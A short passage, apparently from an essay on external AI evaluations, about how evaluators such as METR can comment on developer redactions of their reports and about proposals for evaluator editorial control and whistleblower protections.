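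Readers know about this difference only because METR could see the private version and comment on it. Sizov reported that Anthropic's current terms let METR say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether redactions affect their conclusions, and that agreements preserve any legal right to blow the whistle. Under terms like these, Lee could not give Alder's findings to Dana, but he could still warn the public that Alder had redacted something important.
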